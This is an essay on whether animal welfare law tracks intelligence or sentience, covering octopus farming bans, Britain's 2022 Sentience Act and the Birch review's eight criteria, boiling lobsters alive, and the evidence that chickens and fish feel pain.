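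Some scientists doubt that octopuses feel pain. *Designing Brains for Pain* cites experiments in which researchers removed parts of octopuses' brains. Without one system of lobes, an octopus still swims away from harm and can still learn from electric shocks to avoid something it sees. If pain explained all this behaviour, the brain would have to produce pain separately in several places, which the paper argues is unlikely given how those regions are wired. The argument is serious, but it assumes that scientists know what wiring pain requires, and a brain that evolved separately might produce pain in a different way.

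One of the eight criteria is sophisticated learning, so intelligence counts here as evidence of sentience. Many countries protected octopuses in laboratories before Crook's experiment, and she thought their rules relied on the untested assumption that intelligent animals can feel pain. Her experiment tested for pain more directly.

### The Canary Islands farm and the bans

In 2021 the Spanish seafood company Nueva Pescanova applied to build the world's first commercial octopus farm in the port of Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria. It planned to produce 3,000 tonnes a year from up to a million octopuses, according to Pilar (2026), in *Nueva Pescanova abandona el polémico proyecto para crear la primera granja*. Animal groups had three main objections, according to Arce (2026), in *Adiós a la granja de pulpos de Nueva Pescanova tras cinco años*: the octopuses' high cognitive capacity, the way the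 company would raise and kill them, and the effect on the environment. In 2023 the Canary Islands' environmental assessment commission found the company's simplified paperwork insufficient and demanded a full impact study.

Washington's legislators banned octopus farming in March 2024, although nobody was farming octopuses there or proposing to. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a wider ban that September. The California law makes it a crime to farm octopuses for people to eat, and businesses there may not sell, possess or transport farmed octopus, wherever it was farmed.

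Senators Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, proposed a national ban on octopus farming and imports in July 2024 and again in 2025. Their bill sets fines of up to $100,000 and exempts aquariums and research. Whitehouse explained that octopuses are "among the most intelligent creatures in the oceans", as quoted in Species Unite's *Protect Octopuses from Commercial Farming in the U.S*.

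Washington's 2024 law did not stop shops and restaurants from selling octopus farmed elsewhere. A bill to ban those sales, with fines of up to $1,000, stalled in a House committee in 2025. In January 2026 the same committee approved it by six votes to five and sent it to the House Rules Committee, which decides what the full House votes on. *Washington may ban sales of farmed octopus* (Cornfield, 2026) reported that all the Democrats voted for it and all the Republicans against. Adam Bernbaum, a Democrat, supported the bill because, he said, octopuses "are intelligent creatures". Tom Dent, the committee's lead Republican, agreed that they are intelligent but still opposed the bill.

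Meanwhile the Canary Islands project was failing. The full impact study had not arrived, and in May 2026 the port authority began proceedings to let the concession lapse. In July Nueva Pescanova asked to withdraw (Europa Press, *Nueva Pescanova descarta la granja de pulpos en el puerto*, 2026). Its reasons included long administrative delays and uncertainty about environmental procedures, according to an announcement by the Aquatic Life Institute, a campaign group (Ohlemeier, *Plans for World's First Commercial Octopus Farm Have been Abandoned*, 2026). The institute credited years of campaigning. Campaigners had pressed for closer scrutiny and may well have helped to stop the farm, but the procedure they used concerned environmental effects, not the animal's intelligence.

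The port authority accepted the withdrawal on 8 October 2026. On the same day, more than a hundred organisations asked the European Commission to ban octopus farming throughout the EU and the sale of farmed octopus from other countries. Their letter, Animal Law Europe's *NGOs call for an EU ban on octopus farming* (2026), describes octopuses as "sentient, highly intelligent, and largely solitary". In Colombia, Senator Esmeralda Hernández Silva has proposed a ban that also covers intensive farming of squid and cuttlefish and imports from such farms. Legislators have also introduced bills in Chile, Mexico, France, Italy and Spain. However, Compassion in World Farming's *Stop octopus farming and the expansion of carnivorous aquaculture* mentions reports of possible projects in Spain, Japan and Mexico.

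### California's reasons, in order

California's legislators set out their reasons in five findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3162* (2024):

- Octopuses are "highly intelligent, curious, problem-solving animals". They are also conscious and sentient, and can feel pain, stress, fear and pleasure.
- They have long-term memories, recognise individual people and find their way by landmarks.
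- They have large brains for their size, use tools, and behave in ways that suggest a level of consciousness.
- They are solitary and can become aggressive towards each other in captivity.
- They are carnivores, so farming them would further deplete fish stocks, and it would also produce nitrogen and phosphorus waste.

The legislators mentioned intelligence first, then consciousness, then sentience and pain. The order may mean little, since politicians often begin with whatever the public finds most appealing, but the legislators also gave intelligence the most space. They never explained why it matters. They came closest when they mentioned learning and tool use alongside signs of consciousness, which treats intelligence as evidence of consciousness.

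California's argument for the ban depends more on sentience than on intelligence, although it mentions intelligence first. Without any mention of intelligence, the findings would still describe an animal that can feel pain and fear, and that fights when farmers keep it with others. That is a good case for a ban. If octopuses solved puzzles but felt nothing, a bare tank could not bore them and an attack could not hurt them. The only remaining reasons for the ban would be pollution and harm to fish stocks, which have nothing to do with the octopus's mind.

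The legislators contradicted themselves slightly in the findings by crediting octopuses with "social bonds" and then calling them asocial. As evidence of aggression, they cited Birch, Burn and colleagues' 2021 *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, from the London School of Economics, which also helped persuade Britain to recognise octopuses as sentient in law. They did not mention slaughter, one of the campaigners' main complaints.

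### Which objections depend on intelligence?

Campaigners make four main objections to the farms, and only the one about boredom clearly depends on intelligence. The table also compares octopus farming with catching wild octopus and with intensive pig farming.

| Objection to octopus farming | Depends on intelligence? | Applies to catching wild octopus? | Applies to intensive pig farming? |
|---|---|---|---|
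| Bare tanks bore a curious animal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Crowded octopuses attack and eat each other | No | No | Partly: crowded pigs bite each other |
| No accepted humane way to kill them | No | Yes | Partly: carbon dioxide distresses pigs |
| Farms would use wild fish as feed | No | No | Very little |

The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Opposing the Cultivation and Trade of Octopus Produced through Unethical Strategies* argues that octopuses need complex surroundings for mental stimulation, and notes that they are famous for escaping from aquariums. The need for stimulation is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the claim that octopuses feel pain. The eight criteria that Schnell and colleagues use are about pain, and an octopus could meet all of them without being prone to boredom. Octopuses could also be escaping to find food or get away from bad water.

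The evidence on cannibalism is more concrete. HERBIVORE CLUB's *Colombia Wants to Ban an Industry Before It Starts* (2026) reports that Colombia's bill cites a Mexican farm where mortality reached 52%, with 30% attributed to cannibalism. A farmer could reduce the fighting by giving each octopus its own tank, but that would be expensive and might make boredom worse. One bad farm also doesn't show that every farm would be as bad. But the organisations that wrote to the European Commission claim that better conditions could not solve the welfare problems.

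They say the proposed method of slaughter was ice slurry, which kills the animal by cold, and that the European Food Safety Authority and the World Organisation for Animal Health consider it inhumane. According to Colombia's bill, nobody has scientifically validated a way to stun an octopus before slaughter. Someone may invent one, which would remove this objection but not the objections to how the animals live.

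### The industry's case

Nueva Pescanova promised that its farm would bring 65 million euros of investment, about 300 jobs and exports (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026, *La granja de pulpos que prometía 65 millones y 300 empleos huye*), though nobody ever put a figure on the net economic benefit. The other argument for farming is that it would increase supply. Every octopus people eat now comes from the sea or from small-scale operations, and a farm producing 3,000 tonnes a year could meet some of the demand without anyone catching more wild octopuses.

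Whether octopus farming would help marine life depends partly on what the octopuses eat. California's legislators put the weight of feed at about three times the weight of octopus, so 3,000 tonnes of octopus would need about 9,000 tonnes. Wild octopuses also eat, but they catch their own prey. If the feed were whole wild fish, sparing wild octopuses would mean catching a greater weight of other animals, many of which may also be sentient. Trimmings from fish processing would be a better feed, if a farm could get enough of them. Farmed octopus would also have to replace some of the wild catch. If it made octopus cheaper and people ate more of it, fishers might catch as many as before.

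Although this is a reasonable argument for letting a company try, it is a weak justification for serious suffering. Three hundred jobs matter to a port, but the same investment could create jobs in a business that doesn't confine a million animals a year.

### Wild octopus and pigs

None of these bans stops people from eating octopus. Most of the octopus in Washington's restaurants is wild, and Bernbaum said that the sales bill was not intended to limit consumption. Because wild octopuses are as intelligent as farmed ones, the laws make more sense as a judgment about how an animal lives than as recognition of a right not to be eaten. A wild octopus hunts and explores until someone catches it, whereas a farmed one would spend its life in a tank, which a person can object to without thinking it wrong to kill an octopus.

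That explanation does not cover slaughter. If killing a farmed octopus in ice is wrong because it suffers, killing one that way on a fishing boat is equally wrong. Other methods include clubbing, cutting and suffocation. None of the farming bans sets a standard for killing wild octopuses.

The law on pigs is harder to explain. Intensive pig farming is legal in both states, although Californian voters approved a minimum space requirement for breeding pigs in 2018. Pigs remember, solve problems and need something to do. The evidence that they feel pain is at least as strong as it is for octopuses, because their brains are much more like ours. Claiming that octopuses are cleverer does not justify the difference in law either, because a pig's intelligence is even harder to compare with an octopus's than with a dog's.

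### Banning an industry before it starts

A critic can therefore accuse the legislators of protecting a clever animal where nobody farmed it, but not the clever animals that their own voters raise and eat. Piazza and Loughnan's participants likewise took intelligence seriously in an invented animal that they had no stake in eating. Spain also fits the accusation. A company there had money to invest, and delays and environmental procedures ended the farm without a national ban. However, the vote in Washington shows that politicians can divide over octopuses even when no octopus farmers are lobbying them.

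Supporters reply that a ban makes sense because no industry exists yet. Murkowski wanted to stop American companies from taking part in octopus farming "before it takes root". A ban now would close no farms and eliminate no jobs, so it needs to prevent only a little harm to be worthwhile. If it made one farm the size of Nueva Pescanova's five percentage points less likely, it would spare an average of 50,000 octopuses a year from being farmed (1,000,000 × 0.05). A ban on intensive pig farming would prevent far more suffering, but it would put thousands of people out of work and be much harder to pass. Someone who wants to protect both animals could sensibly begin with octopuses.

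This is a good answer to the complaint about timing, but it gives intelligence no special importance, because it is just as easy to prevent the farming of an unintelligent animal that can suffer. The organisations that wrote to the European Commission accept something close to this. They want to stop fish farming from expanding to any new carnivorous species, and their main example besides the octopus is the bluefin tuna, which can eat up to 3,000 kilograms of wild fish on a farm. They object to confining tuna because it is large and migrates long distances, and make no claim about its intelligence.

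The reply also makes an animal's protection depend on when people began to farm it. If companies had been farming octopuses since 1950 and were only now proposing to farm pigs, the same reasoning would protect the pigs but not the octopuses.

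## Lobsters and crabs: a British legal line based on sentience

In 2022 the British Parliament recognised octopuses and lobsters as sentient in the same Act, although of the two, only octopuses have a reputation for cleverness. The government had asked whether these animals can feel, so the decision did not require evidence that lobsters are intelligent.

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) commissioned the review behind the Act from a team at the London School of Economics, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Two experts chosen by Defra checked the work, and the team published it in November 2021. They drew on more than 300 studies of cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and decapods (an order of about 15,000 species of crustacean, including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps).

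### Eight criteria

A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away by reflex and feels the pain afterwards. An influential list of criteria for sentience from 1991 asked whether an animal responds to injury much as a human would, which Birch and colleagues thought was too vague and too easy to satisfy. They drew up eight criteria of their own:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that detect harmful things such as extreme heat.
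2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or its own brain chemicals change how it responds to harm.
5. It weighs harm against reward when it decides what to do.
6. It tends or guards the part of its body that hurts.
7. It learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways of avoiding harm.
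8. When injured, it seeks out a painkiller or a place where it can get one.

The team rated how confident they were that each group of animals meets each criterion. "Very high" confidence means the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, "high" means it convinced them although some doubt remains, and "low" means there is little evidence either way. They then counted the criteria on which a group had a high or very high rating. Seven or eight such ratings count as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, three or four as substantial evidence and two as some evidence. With one or none, sentience is unknown or unlikely. The table applies this scale to their ratings.

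| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 1, 2, 6 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps | 1, 2 | Some |
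| Penaeid shrimps, a family that people farm | 1 | Unknown |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |

The grades measure the strength of the evidence, not how much an animal feels or how much it matters. Octopuses and true crabs get the highest grades partly because scientists have studied them most. Hardly anyone has studied penaeid shrimps for signs of sentience. The team never had high confidence that a group failed a criterion. Grading the evidence is fairer to little-studied animals than Varner's classes, which group an untested cow with an animal that has failed every test.

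Birch and colleagues recommended that the law protect all cephalopods and all decapods, including the poorly studied ones. They pointed out that much of the evidence of sentience in mammals comes from laboratory rats, yet nobody demands separate proof for every other mammal species. They also thought the evidence for decapods was not dramatically weaker than that for cephalopods, so a law that covers octopuses should also cover crabs.

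### Hermit crabs, shocks and shells

The fifth criterion shows how the team used experiments. Hermit crabs live in the empty shells of other animals and prefer some kinds of shell to others. Robert Elwood's group at Queen's University Belfast gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells and recorded when they came out. If the crabs were weighing the shock against the value of the shell, they should tolerate more to keep a good one, whereas a simple reflex should not depend on the shell's quality.

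The crabs left good shells at an average of 17.7 volts and poor ones at 15.0 volts. In a second experiment, every crab received 8 volts. Eight of the 22 crabs in poor shells left (36%), compared with four of the 33 in good shells (12%).

Birch and colleagues found problems with both results. The first had a p-value of .0465, but only because the researchers used a test that counts only differences in the direction they had predicted. The more common test, which counts differences in either direction, would have given .093, which is not significant by the usual standard. The second result was only just significant, at .047. The two kinds of shell also have different shapes, so the wires may have touched the crabs more closely in the poor shells and given them a stronger shock.

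Elwood's group later tried changing the smell of the water. Crabs that could smell a predator were much more likely to stay in their shells, even at 25 volts, as expected if they were weighing the shock against the danger outside. However, a strong smell of mussel, a food, had the same effect, and a crab comparing its options would presumably be keener to go out when it smelled a meal. Smell clearly affects the decision, but perhaps only by damping down a reflex. The review team therefore gave hermit crabs a medium rating on this criterion, and no other animal in the review, including the octopus, was rated higher.

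The evidence for the sixth criterion is stronger. Edible crabs touched the wound more often when researchers removed a claw by hand than when they made the crab shed the claw itself, as crabs do to escape. In another study, researchers injected formalin, an irritant, into one claw of shore crabs. The crabs rubbed that claw with the other, and for the next three minutes they put the uninjured claw to the ground about four times as often as the injected one. A simple withdrawal reflex would not explain the rubbing.

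### Learning as evidence

Some of the criteria test mental abilities. The fifth requires an animal to weigh unlike things against each other, the seventh requires learning, and an animal usually meets the eighth by learning where it felt relief. As with octopuses, intelligence counts here only as evidence of sentience. A crab that learns to avoid a shock in five trials gains no advantage over one that needs fifty. Clawed lobsters and hermit crabs reached the "substantial" grade without a high rating for learning.

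Birch and colleagues also recognised that some kinds of learning are better evidence of feeling than others. People seem to learn simple associations unconsciously, so learning that a light predicts a shock is weak evidence. Reversal learning, the test Comstock relied on for cattle, is more strongly connected with consciousness, as is learning to link two events separated by a gap in time. The team counted all these kinds of learning as relevant and did not require animals to be able to plan ahead or reflect.

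This leaves a bias in favour of intelligent animals. An animal that cannot remember which chamber brought relief cannot meet the eighth criterion by that test, however much its injury hurts. The bias does limited harm as long as people take a low rating to mean that too little is known about whether the animal is sentient. It would do more harm if ministers treated the number of criteria an animal meets as a measure of how much protection it deserves.

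### What the 2022 Act requires

The government announced on 19 November 2021 that it would extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to all decapods and cephalopods, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). In response to Birch and colleagues, the animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, said that the science was "now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". This went further than the team, who wrote that nobody could put the sentience of invertebrates beyond reasonable doubt and who had not reviewed other molluscs, such as snails and mussels.

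The Act that followed recognises cephalopods, decapods and all vertebrates other than humans as sentient. It also set up the Animal Sentience Committee, a group of experts who can examine any policy decision by UK government ministers. The committee reports on whether ministers have properly considered the harm a policy might do to animals' welfare, and the minister responsible must reply to Parliament within three months.

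The Act does not make it an offence to hurt a lobster, nor does it oblige ministers to choose the kinder policy. A minister who receives a critical report from the committee complies with the Act by replying, even if the reply is that jobs matter more. The committee's remit excludes decisions by ministers in the devolved governments, such as the Welsh one.

The Animal Welfare Act 2006 is much stronger. Francis Taylor Building's *Barking up the Right Tree* (2026) explains that the Act makes it a crime to cause an animal unnecessary suffering and requires people to take reasonable steps to meet the needs of animals in their care. But it covers only vertebrates. Ministers may add invertebrates if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can feel pain or suffer, and Birch and colleagues urged them to add both groups. In a written answer from March 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's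 *Shellfish* (2026), the minister Angela Eagle said the government was still gathering evidence and had made no decision about decapods. Defra was waiting for research on how live decapods travel from sea to plate.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 Act, since Parliament has already accepted that decapods are sentient. Eagle's position makes more sense as a worry about applying the law in practice. A fishmonger with a legal duty to look after live crabs would need to know what good care involves, and so would inspectors.

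### Boiling alive

Under a third law, the Welfare of Animals at the Time of Killing (England) Regulations 2015, anyone who kills an animal must not cause it "any avoidable pain, distress or suffering" and must have the knowledge and skill to do so humanely. The ban on avoidable suffering also covers invertebrates. Wales and Northern Ireland have similar rules.

Campaigners argue that these regulations already forbid boiling lobsters alive. Boiling can take several minutes to kill a lobster, whereas a competent person can split one from end to end in ten seconds or less. If the lobster can suffer and a quicker method is available, boiling causes avoidable suffering, which the regulations forbid. The Animal Law Foundation, a British charity, put this argument to Defra and made clear it would go to court if necessary, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible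 with welfare law* (2025).

The government accepted the conclusion in Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025), published on 22 December. Ministers promised guidance on lawful ways of killing decapods and said it would clarify that live boiling is "not an acceptable killing method". The section on decapods does not mention their intelligence. Elsewhere, ministers describe primates as highly intelligent, but when explaining why the animals are difficult to keep as pets.

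No court had ruled on boiling, although Restaurant Online's headline suggests that one had. The strategy is a policy paper and creates no offence. Guidance would not create one either, because it can only explain how the government interprets the regulations. If a council prosecuted a chef, the court would have to decide for itself whether the lobster's suffering was avoidable. It would probably take the guidance seriously, and a chef who had read it would find it hard to claim that the prosecution was a surprise.

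On 31 March 2026 Eagle told Parliament that the guidance was still "under development", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cephalopods and Shellfish* (2026). In July, UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarised a letter in which the Animal Law Foundation and others asked the Welsh government to issue its own guidance. The letter described the English guidance only as a commitment.

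The best way to kill a decapod depends on its anatomy. A lobster's nerve centres form a chain along its body, so the person killing it has to cut along its whole length. A crab has a compact body with a brain and one large mass of nerve tissue, which a trained person can destroy with two spikes. A specialist electrical device can also kill either animal. Birch and colleagues call electrical stunning before boiling "better than nothing". It is less certain because the shock reduces the nervous system's response to the hot water but does not abolish it.

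The rules may not cover most of the decapods caught in or imported into Britain. The Shellfish Association of Great Britain's *Crustacean Welfare* (2026) predicts that the guidance will apply only to larger crustaceans killed on land, not to prawns and shrimps. Faunalytics' *Benchmarking Industry Progress On Decapod Welfare* reports that Britain catches over 420 million decapods a year and imports a further 5 billion, with a total retail value of over £670 million. That is roughly 12p each, so the great majority must be small.

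### A patchwork of laws

*Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, a letter from the Animal Sentience Committee dated 8 January 2026, compares the animals that different statutes cover. The table gives the laws that matter most here. The row on transport comes from Birch and colleagues.

| Law | What it does | Octopuses and squid | Crabs, lobsters and shrimps | Insects |
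|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Makes ministers answer reports on policies that affect animals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Bans unnecessary suffering and imposes a duty of care | No | No | No |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Requires licences for harmful experiments | Yes | No | No |
| Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007 | Sets standards for farms | No | No | No |
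| Welfare of Animals (Transport) (England) Order 2006 | Bans injury and unnecessary suffering on journeys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Killing regulations 2015 | Ban avoidable suffering during killing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A British scientist needs a licence to do a painful experiment on an octopus but not on a lobster. Elwood's group could give hermit crabs electric shocks without one. Insects are in the last two rows because the wording covers all invertebrates, but this gives them little protection if nobody has decided whether they can suffer.

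Even specialists find the law confusing. In the version of the committee's opinion sent to MPs in February, Meredith and Hawkins (2026) wrote that the killing regulations do not cover cephalopods and decapods. Their own table showed that the regulations do cover invertebrates, and the committee had corrected the sentence by April.

The committee wants all these laws to protect at least the animals on the 2022 list. It argues that all sentient animals "should receive equivalent levels of protection" whatever people use them for. This is close to Singer's equal consideration, but the committee compares a lobster in a laboratory with a lobster in a kitchen and does not discuss whether a lobster's pain matters as much as a dog's. Ministers did not have to reply to the letter because it was not a formal report.

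On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals supported the committee in an open letter to Defra's ministers. The first signatory is Andrew Crump, who worked on the 2021 review. Another, the philosopher Walter Veit (2026), published the text in *Breaking News*. The signatories asked for consistent laws and a clear process for deciding when new evidence should lead to a formal review of an animal's status. Ministers can add animals to the 2022 list by secondary legislation, which is quicker than passing an Act, but nobody has the job of telling them when to consider it. The Animal Sentience Committee does not have that job because its remit is the welfare of sentient animals, not the question of which animals are sentient.

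The lack of regular evidence reviews has already harmed decapods. The campaign group Crustacean Compassion told MPs that the government almost included them and cephalopods in the Animal Welfare Act 2006. A report supporting their sentience came out later that year, but Defra did not commission a review until 2020. The group wanted the evidence on excluded animals reviewed every three years.

### Acting without certainty

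Birch and colleagues argued against requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt when animals may be suffering badly. Britain had already acted on this principle in 1993, when it brought the common octopus under the law on animal experiments. The chairman of the government's advisory committee thought the evidence could not settle whether octopuses feel pain, but wanted to give them the benefit of the doubt.

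In 2017, Birch proposed that one sound experiment finding one credible sign of sentience in one species should be enough to bring its whole order under animal protection law. Crabs, lobsters and shrimps belong to one order, so a good experiment on hermit crabs would count for prawns as well. The 2021 grading scheme is more demanding, since an animal that meets only one criterion stays in the lowest grade. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch asks for precautions in proportion to the risk and thinks that ordinary citizens should help decide what is proportionate.

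Birch's approach differs from Huemer's argument about moral risk. Huemer multiplied the probability of a moral view by the number of victims, so a tiny chance that insects suffer could outweigh almost everything else. Birch first asks whether the evidence makes an animal's sentience a serious possibility, and only then which precautions are worth taking. An animal gets no automatic benefit of the doubt if scientists have tested it repeatedly and found little or no evidence of sentience.

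The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which nearly 600 academics have signed, takes a similar line. Its signatories see strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. They see "at least a realistic possibility" of it in other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, and call it "irresponsible" to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animals. They do not say how likely a possibility must be to count as realistic, or how much anyone should spend on precautions. The signatures are useful to a minister because they show that the view is respectable among researchers, but they add no evidence about crabs or insects.

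### Is the evidence good enough?

The ratings are open to question. Nobody has conclusively recorded a nociceptor in a decapod. The high rating on the nociceptor criterion depends on genes that decapods share with other animals, on behaviour, and on the argument that crustaceans are unlikely to have lost something so useful. One team reported that prawns rub an antenna after researchers put acid on it, but another team tested three other species and saw no rubbing. In one study morphine left crabs limp, which suggests that the drug may have made them less responsive in general.

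Lobsters score on a third criterion because of experiments with crayfish, their close relatives. French researchers stressed crayfish with electric fields and put them in a maze with light and dark arms. The stressed animals avoided the light arms, but explored again when given a drug for human anxiety. The first study used 267 crayfish, and two later studies found much the same effect. This is good evidence of something like anxiety in crayfish. It is a reasonable basis for inferring the same in lobsters, but a weaker one for penaeid shrimps, which belong to a different branch of the decapods.

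The number of criteria an animal meets is also hard to interpret because some of them overlap. The third criterion requires nerves between nociceptors and the brain's integrating regions, so an animal cannot meet it without meeting the first two. Squid score on four criteria, but three of them describe one pathway. Nicola Clayton, the Cambridge psychologist who wrote the review's foreword, wondered whether the fourth and eighth also overlap, since both involve painkillers. Birch and colleagues call their scheme a rule of thumb, and the grades are probably best read that way.

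These doubts would be serious if Britain were deciding whether to close its crab fisheries. They matter less to a cook deciding whether to boil a lobster alive or kill it with a knife. Using the knife takes ten seconds and, if lobsters feel pain, spares the animal several minutes of it.

### Who pays?

Cooks also have to learn how to split a lobster, and stunning machines cost money. The Shellfish Association says that all the major processors already use electrical equipment and that the main supermarkets stopped selling live crustaceans years ago. It expects the guidance to affect mainly fishmongers, restaurants and caterers. It insisted that Defra assess the cost to the industry, then complained that the assessment was minimal and that it had not seen the result. It also believes that Defra decided the main aims of the guidance before consulting the industry.

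Small businesses have a fair complaint if they must buy equipment before the rules are finished. But the association itself expects double spiking and splitting to remain acceptable, so a restaurant would need a trained cook and not necessarily a machine. It has also negotiated discounts on the machines for its members.

Home kitchens are harder to regulate. Birch and colleagues recommended banning the sale of live decapods to untrained people, but Eagle said in December 2025 that the government had no plans for a ban, according to Parallel Parliament's *Shellfish* (2025). Even without a ban, Pressat's *UK Retailers Race Ahead of Live Boiling Ban to Protect Crustacean Welfare* (2026) reports that 19 of the 30 companies in Crustacean Compassion's latest survey have published policies against selling live crustaceans for home cooking.

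Public opinion seems to favour the change. In a YouGov poll that Restaurant Online mentions, almost 80% of people thought it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if the animals experience pain. Respondents did not have to believe that lobsters feel pain, but their answer depended on pain, not intelligence.

### Where does the line stop?

Caplan would ask why insects are not on the list if crabs are. Birch and colleagues used research on insects to make their case for crabs. They noted that insects have nociceptors, and that decapods have a version of a gene without which fruit flies no longer avoid harmful heat. They also compared the integrating regions of a crab's brain with the mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain involved in learning. It would be inconsistent to accept these findings as evidence about crabs but ignore them when considering flies.

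Birch and colleagues thought that, on current evidence, sea anemones and jellyfish would not convincingly meet any of the eight criteria. The evidence for insects is somewhere between that for jellyfish and that for crabs, and the result may differ between kinds of insect and between larvae and adults. The open letter's signatories asked ministers for a way to decide whether insects are sentient, because evidence is emerging that some may be, including kinds farmed for food and animal feed.

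The complaint about arbitrary thresholds applies here too. Evidence that an animal is sentient counts as "strong" if the animal meets five criteria but not if it meets only four, and nobody can show that the line belongs exactly there. But the number is only a rule for judging when evidence is good enough, and there can be reasons to set it higher or lower. For example, people reasonably ask for less evidence before taking an easy precaution than before taking a burdensome one.

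For the same reason, recognising insects would not oblige people to live in tents, as Caplan thought Huemer should if insect pain mattered. If insects were added to the 2022 Act, the committee could ask whether ministers had considered them, and a minister could answer that roads are worth the harm to insects. Insect farmers, however, control how the animals live and die. If one method of killing them is much quicker than another and costs about the same, a small chance that insects can suffer is reason enough to use the quicker method.

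## Chickens and fish: credited with little intelligence, killed in the largest numbers

The average beef carcass weighs more than a hundred times as much as a chicken's, so choosing between beef and chicken affects how many animals die. Someone who gives up meat from clever animals and eats chicken or fish instead may therefore cause far more deaths. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a chicken's or a fish's suffering counts, which researchers have tried to quantify.

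### How many animals

Governments report slaughter figures to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), people killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens. The total rose 1.85% from 2023, while the human population grew at less than half that rate. The table gives the FAO's counts for 2021, from Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023), and an estimate for farmed fish.

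| Animal | Number killed in a year | Number killed for each cow, bull or steer |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 332 million | 1 |
| Pigs | 1.4 billion | 4 |
| Chickens | 73.8 billion | 222 |
| Farmed fish | roughly 77 billion, perhaps nearly twice that | 230 or more |

The chicken figure leaves out the male chicks that hatcheries kill because they will never lay eggs. British hatcheries kill 40 to 45 million of them a year, according to Defra.

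The number for fish is much less certain because the FAO publishes only their weight. The 77 billion is the midpoint of an estimate by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, and Alison Mood and colleagues estimated almost twice as many. Neither figure includes wild fish, and Mood and Phil Brooke have put the wild catch at between one and two trillion fish a year. British statistics also record farmed fish mainly by weight. In its *Update to the 2014 FAWC Opinion on the welfare of farmed fish* (2023), the Animal Welfare Committee asked the government's statisticians to start estimating the number of individual fish, since each sentient animal experiences its own welfare.

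### What chickens can do and feel

In 2009 the Italian researchers Rosa Rugani, Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with small plastic balls, which the chicks treated as companions. While a chick watched, the researchers hid the balls behind two screens and sometimes moved a few from one screen to the other. The chicks usually went to the screen that ended up hiding more balls, even if it had hidden fewer at the start. The experiment shows only that chicks can keep track of small numbers of things they care about.

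Hens can also wait for a better reward. In an experiment that Siobhan Abeyesinghe and colleagues published in 2005, hens chose between a short feed after two seconds and a much longer one after six, and mostly chose to wait. Waiting four extra seconds is far from long-term planning, but it shows more self-control than most people would expect of a hen.

People who work with chickens seem to revise their opinion of them. Susan Hazel and colleagues at the University of Adelaide surveyed students before and after a class in which they trained chickens with food rewards. Afterwards the students were more likely to say that chickens were intelligent and could feel bored, frustrated or happy. The title of the 2015 paper quotes one student as saying that chickens were "a lot smarter than I originally thought". Successfully training a bird may also have made the students fonder of chickens.

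The best-known evidence that chickens feel pain comes from lame birds. Farmers breed meat chickens to grow so fast that many struggle to stand by six weeks of age. In a study from 2000, Danbury and colleagues offered lame and healthy chickens two feeds of different colours, one containing the painkiller carprofen. The lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than the healthy ones did, and they ate more of it the lamer they were. Seeking out a painkiller when injured is one of the eight criteria for sentience that Birch's team later applied to octopuses and crabs.

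Researchers are almost as confident that chickens are sentient as they are that pigs are. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives average probabilities of sentience of about 93% for pigs, 91% for cows and 88% for chickens. Pigs and chickens differ much less on this measure than in their reputations for intelligence.

### What fish can do and feel

By 1996, the Farm Animal Welfare Council, an official advisory body in Britain, thought fish probably felt pain. In its *Report on the welfare of farmed fish*, it pointed out that fish have receptors, nerve pathways and chemical transmitters for pain very similar to those of mammals, and that they learn to avoid places where something has injured them.

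Stronger behavioural evidence followed in 2003, when Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle injected acetic acid or bee venom into the lips of rainbow trout, a species that British farmers raise for food. The trout rocked from side to side, and those given acid also rubbed their lips on the gravel. Both groups took nearly three hours to start eating again, about twice as long as trout injected with salt water. Sneddon found that morphine reduced the rocking and rubbing. She later reported that zebrafish, which normally prefer a tank with plants and gravel, moved to a bare, brightly lit one after a painful injection if the water there contained an anaesthetic.

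Some scientists doubt that fish feel pain. The Australian neuroscientist Brian Key argues that they cannot, because they lack the cortex that produces pain in humans. This would be decisive if only a mammal's cortex could produce pain, but birds also lack a mammal's layered cortex, and few people conclude that a lame chicken feels nothing. Anyone using Key's argument needs to show which features of the cortex matter and that no part of a fish's brain does the same job. The Animal Welfare Committee now considers it widely accepted that fish are sentient and perceive pain, and adds that this conclusion "does not depend on humans feeling empathy for fish".

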